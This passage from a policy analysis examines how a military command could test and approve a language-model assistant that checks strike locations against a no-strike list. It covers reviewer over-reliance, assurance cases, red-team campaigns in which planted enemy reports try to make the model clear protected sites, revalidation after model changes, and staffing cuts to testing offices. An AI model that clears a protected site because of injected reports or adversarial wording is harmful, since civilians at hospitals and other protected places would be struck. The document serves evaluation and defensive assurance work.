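Experiments on *over-reliance*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them, give little hope of that. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Those who worked alone caught 97% of the events they had to look for. Those with an automated aid that usually warned them caught only 59% of the events it missed. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the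 least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 queries, or 2.4 times a year. A reviewer who misses 41% of the errors, as the volunteers with the aid did, would let through about one critical failure a year instead of one a century.

Checking a list is easier than reading a mammogram because the right answer is written down, so planners may do better. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that language models invite too much deference because they write fluently and give precise coordinates. The command can test how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping wrong clearances into their work during an exercise. These should be rare, because people miss more errors when errors are uncommon. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half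 the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Even at 1 wrong clearance in 100 replies, a test with 714 wrong clearances would take 71,400 reviews, and it would still overstate how well reviewers do in real work, where they would almost never see an error.

A better arrangement is to hide the assistant's reply until the reviewer has used the location and the list to reach an answer. The software then compares the two answers. This takes as long as checking by hand, so the command would probably use it only for places it intends to strike. Reviewers who consult the same outdated record as the assistant will still make the same errors, as the soldiers at the Patriot batteries repeated the errors in their radar picture.

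### An assurance case for the assistant

The official who decides will have test results, a proof, an audit of the list and a red-team report, each from a different office. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose gathering such material into one assurance case. They work at the Pentagon's AI office, the research organization MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Under their framework, developers start with one overall claim, that the system will do its job within its defined scope without unacceptable risk. They then break that claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

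They give a good reason for having a single argument. If a cybersecurity team looks only for familiar software flaws and a safety board looks only at mechanical reliability, both can miss an adversarial input that makes a robot move dangerously. Similarly, one office could approve the no-strike assistant's network and another could approve its answers, without either checking what happens when an enemy plants a report.

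A short case for the assistant could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly clears a listed site at most once in 10,000 queries | 29,956 real queries without a critical failure | Future queries resemble the records, and the grader works | A common kind of query that the records lack |
| The coordinate check misses at most 0.42% of those errors | 714 failures, all caught | The failures resemble those in the field | A stale list that both parts use |
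| Planners never see "unrestricted" when the check finds a match | A machine-checked proof about the code | The command installed the code that the proof covers | A chat window that shows the model's raw reply |
| Enemy reports can't produce a clearance | The same proof, and 200 failed red-team campaigns | Reports reach the model by no other route | A planner who pastes a report into the question box |
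| The list includes the protected places | 300 places from an independent source, all on the list | The source is itself complete | One hospital missing from the list |

The last row is by far the weakest. An audit of 300 places can show only that at most 1% are missing from the list. If planners ask about missing places as often as listed ones, a 1% gap would allow about 240 wrong clearances a year, compared with one a century from the first two rows. An official who saw the whole table would put more money into improving the list rather than into more test queries. The official might also require someone to check the site against recent imagery before an "unrestricted" reply could count as clearance to strike.

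Kapusta and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to each program, so the official can't use their framework to decide whether one failure a century is good enough. The framework also doesn't prevent people from writing an argument for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case, which should have identified the fire hazard, had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The last column of the table is a partial defense against this, especially if someone outside the program fills it in.

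### The British approach

Britain has required safety cases for military equipment for many years. In November 2024 it also issued a directive on AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI systems from planning through development and testing to use. Defence organizations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee compliance, and projects with greater ethical risks need approval at a higher level.

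The American DoD Manual 5000.101 gives testers more detail on how to build a test set and what attacks to try, but it excludes language models. Britain's JSP 936 gives more detail on who has to take responsibility. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate. A British official would have a clearer idea of whose approval the no-strike assistant needs, but would still have to choose a limit such as 4.2 in 10 million.

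### Four possible decisions

If the assistant passes both tests and the rest of the assurance case holds, the official can approve it for the conditions that the evaluators tested.

If the evidence covers less than the command wants, the official can approve a narrower operating envelope. Suppose the coordinate check isn't ready, and the only result is the model's bound of 1 in 10,000 per query. The command's tolerance of a 1% risk per year allows about 100 queries a year on listed sites. One small planning cell could use the assistant within that limit, but the whole command, with 24,000 queries a year, could not. The envelope could also exclude whole types of query, such as references to a building's former use. The software has to enforce these limits, because a tired planner may forget a warning in the user guide.

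The official can also approve a trial in which planners keep checking every location by hand and record their answers before seeing the assistant's. In three months, the assistant would receive about 6,000 queries about listed sites. If it had no failures, that would show only that its failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. The trial therefore can't replace the tests, but it can show whether real queries match the test set, whether the drift alarms work, and whether planners stop checking by hand once they trust the assistant.

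The conditions for ending a trial should be in writing before it starts. If the system met its limit, the chance of at least one critical failure in 6,000 queries would be 0.25%, so a single wrong clearance is enough reason to stop. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends a similar sequence for AI models in general. Operational tests would begin in low-stakes settings with unclassified information and move gradually to more serious ones, and any worrying behavior would send the model back to developmental testing. The paper also recommends that agencies write acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes. A trial also needs an end date, because without one the system could stay in use without anyone having decided to approve it.

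Finally, the official can refuse approval. One wording that reliably leads the model to clear a hospital as a target is reason enough to refuse if planners use it even once in a million queries, unless the coordinate check catches the error. After a refusal, planners may give the no-strike list to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested for the task, so the official should prevent that at the same time.

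### Changes that void the evidence

An approval covers one version of the system. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and after anyone identifies a risk the developers didn't foresee. For the no-strike assistant, different changes affect different evidence.

| Change | Evidence it voids | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, standing instructions or sampling settings | The model's failure rate, the 714 failures and the red-team results | All three, with fresh queries and failures |
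| New source of retrieved documents | The model's failure rate and the red-team results for that source | Queries with such documents attached, and planted reports |
| New supplier or format for the list | The check's miss rate and the audit | The 714 failures, and 300 places |
| New region or mission | The match between test and field queries, and the audit | Queries from the new planners, and 300 local places |
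| New screen layout | Any evidence about human reviewers | Planted errors in an exercise |

Even a small change to the standing instructions calls for a full test, because those instructions are part of every input. An added line such as "answer in one word" could turn many replies of "check by hand" into "unrestricted". Evaluators can start by rerunning the old queries. If the assistant fails, they know within minutes and don't need the full test, but they still need it if the assistant passes.

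The proof about the code still holds when the model changes, so splitting the system into two parts saves work at every update as well as in the first test.

Evaluators also have to know when a system has changed. When a model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can alter it without telling anyone. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered national security agencies to make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps evaluators if the contract defines "materially modify". A vendor could in good faith consider a minor adjustment immaterial, so the command should insist that any change to the model, its instructions or its sampling settings counts.

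### A new model every 30 days

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo signed on January 9, Hegseth directed the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where the department should remove "blockers".

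The board could waive most of the tests described here. The law requires operational tests for major weapons programs, but a text tool for planners is unlikely to be one. The department's own instructions would be the main source of its testing requirements, and the board can waive those.

The supply of fresh queries, not computer time, is the obstacle to a 30-day schedule. A thousand copies of the assistant can answer 29,956 queries in about a minute. But twelve new models a year would need about 359,000 fresh queries, and the command's planners take 15 years to send that many about listed sites.

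Evaluators could reuse one secret set if they told the vendor only whether each version had passed, and retired the set after the first failure. To keep 95% confidence over 12 versions, they would need a set of 54,804 queries, a little over two years of records. They would still need new failures for the coordinate check, because each model fails differently. Red-teaming is the slowest part. If each team spends a week on a campaign, running 200 campaigns in a month would take about 50 teams.

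A command could therefore meet the target for a model that drafts emails, but probably not for one that helps decide what to strike. The command could keep the older model for the no-strike check while the rest of the headquarters moved to the new one. The strategy makes this harder, because Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". An older model that has passed its tests is still safer for this task than a newer one with better benchmark scores and no test results.

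The department also now has more models to test. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on May 1 it raised the number of AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not increase its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

### The missing test methods

NSPM-11 makes assurance one of four aims, alongside faster adoption, and its definitions of reliability and robustness give evaluators two properties to measure. It also ordered standard test methods for measuring them. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit these methods for review. A separate plan for computing resources, due on September 3, was to include a test range for AI in national security, if Congress provided the money.

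By early December, neither the methods nor the range appeared to have been announced. The officials may still have met their deadlines, because the order allows for classified methods and requires publication only "where appropriate". In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary government program to test companies' models, but it is unclear whether that program will use the methods ordered in June.

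Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, see merit in the memorandum. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that it requires both speed and safeguards, but adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and doubts that this administration will carry out the parts about accountability. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office to lead assurance and directs no funding to it. This is a fair criticism of the whole effort, although the order does specify who must write the test methods.

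### Fewer people to check

There are also fewer independent evaluators now that Hegseth has cut DOT&E's staff. In the memo ordering the cuts, he argued that redundant work in the office was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The watchdog group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that the memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

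Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now oversee programs in fields they don't know. They also worried that the services could use a faster acquisition route, the "middle tier", to avoid some operational tests. In testing a language model, the loss of expertise may do more damage than the loss of staff hours, because a tester who doesn't understand that results from paraphrased queries are correlated could accept 3,000 queries as 3,000 independent trials.

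The office responsible for safe use of AI across the department is small too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which covers GAO's October findings, reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. The council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's duties and meeting schedule and deal with the staff shortage, and the department agreed.

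GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and four had not identified its operational risks. The Air Force said that vendors' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Ten projects out of at least 378 can't show how common these problems are, but an official who makes monitoring a condition of approving a trial needs to know that it will happen.

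### The costs of delay and of haste

In his strategy, Hegseth argues for speed in general terms. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In NSPM-11, the White House adds that AI can protect American troops and make operations more precise, with less harm to civilians. If that is true, each month of testing also allows harm to troops and civilians that AI could have prevented.

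In the no-strike example, if planners working by hand err once in 1,000 queries and the assistant errs once in 10,000, each month of delay causes an average of 1.8 additional wrong clearances. Someone who insists on an error rate of 4.2 in 10 million before anyone may use the assistant is accountable for those additional errors.

Supporters of speed can also point to the heavily armored trucks known as MRAPs. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority because roadside bombs were killing troops in Iraq, and the department ordered thousands before operational testing was complete. Gates and others credited the trucks with saving many lives. But the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that the trucks saved no more lives than medium-armored vehicles costing about a third as much.

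In June 2025 Senator Warren urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts to DOT&E, saying they "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that commercial models pose greater security risks than models built for military use. She says that independent assessment of vendors' claims has always been a core requirement for safety-critical systems, and that such assessments usually take much longer than the Pentagon's recent AI contracts allowed.

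Kane and Chaudhry accept that it was right to drop many of the old rules, but they think the compressed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and stop using it. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which suggests that testing rules were not the only thing slowing it down.

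Both sides make claims about error rates that nobody seems to have published. The estimate of 1.8 wrong clearances a month depends on planners making ten times as many errors as the assistant. If they are equally good, waiting causes no additional wrong clearances, and if the assistant is worse, each month of delay prevents some. The command could compare them by giving its planners and the assistant the same queries. If error rates are around 1 in 1,000, several thousand queries would be enough to tell whether the assistant is much better or much worse. Planners could keep checking by hand in the meantime.
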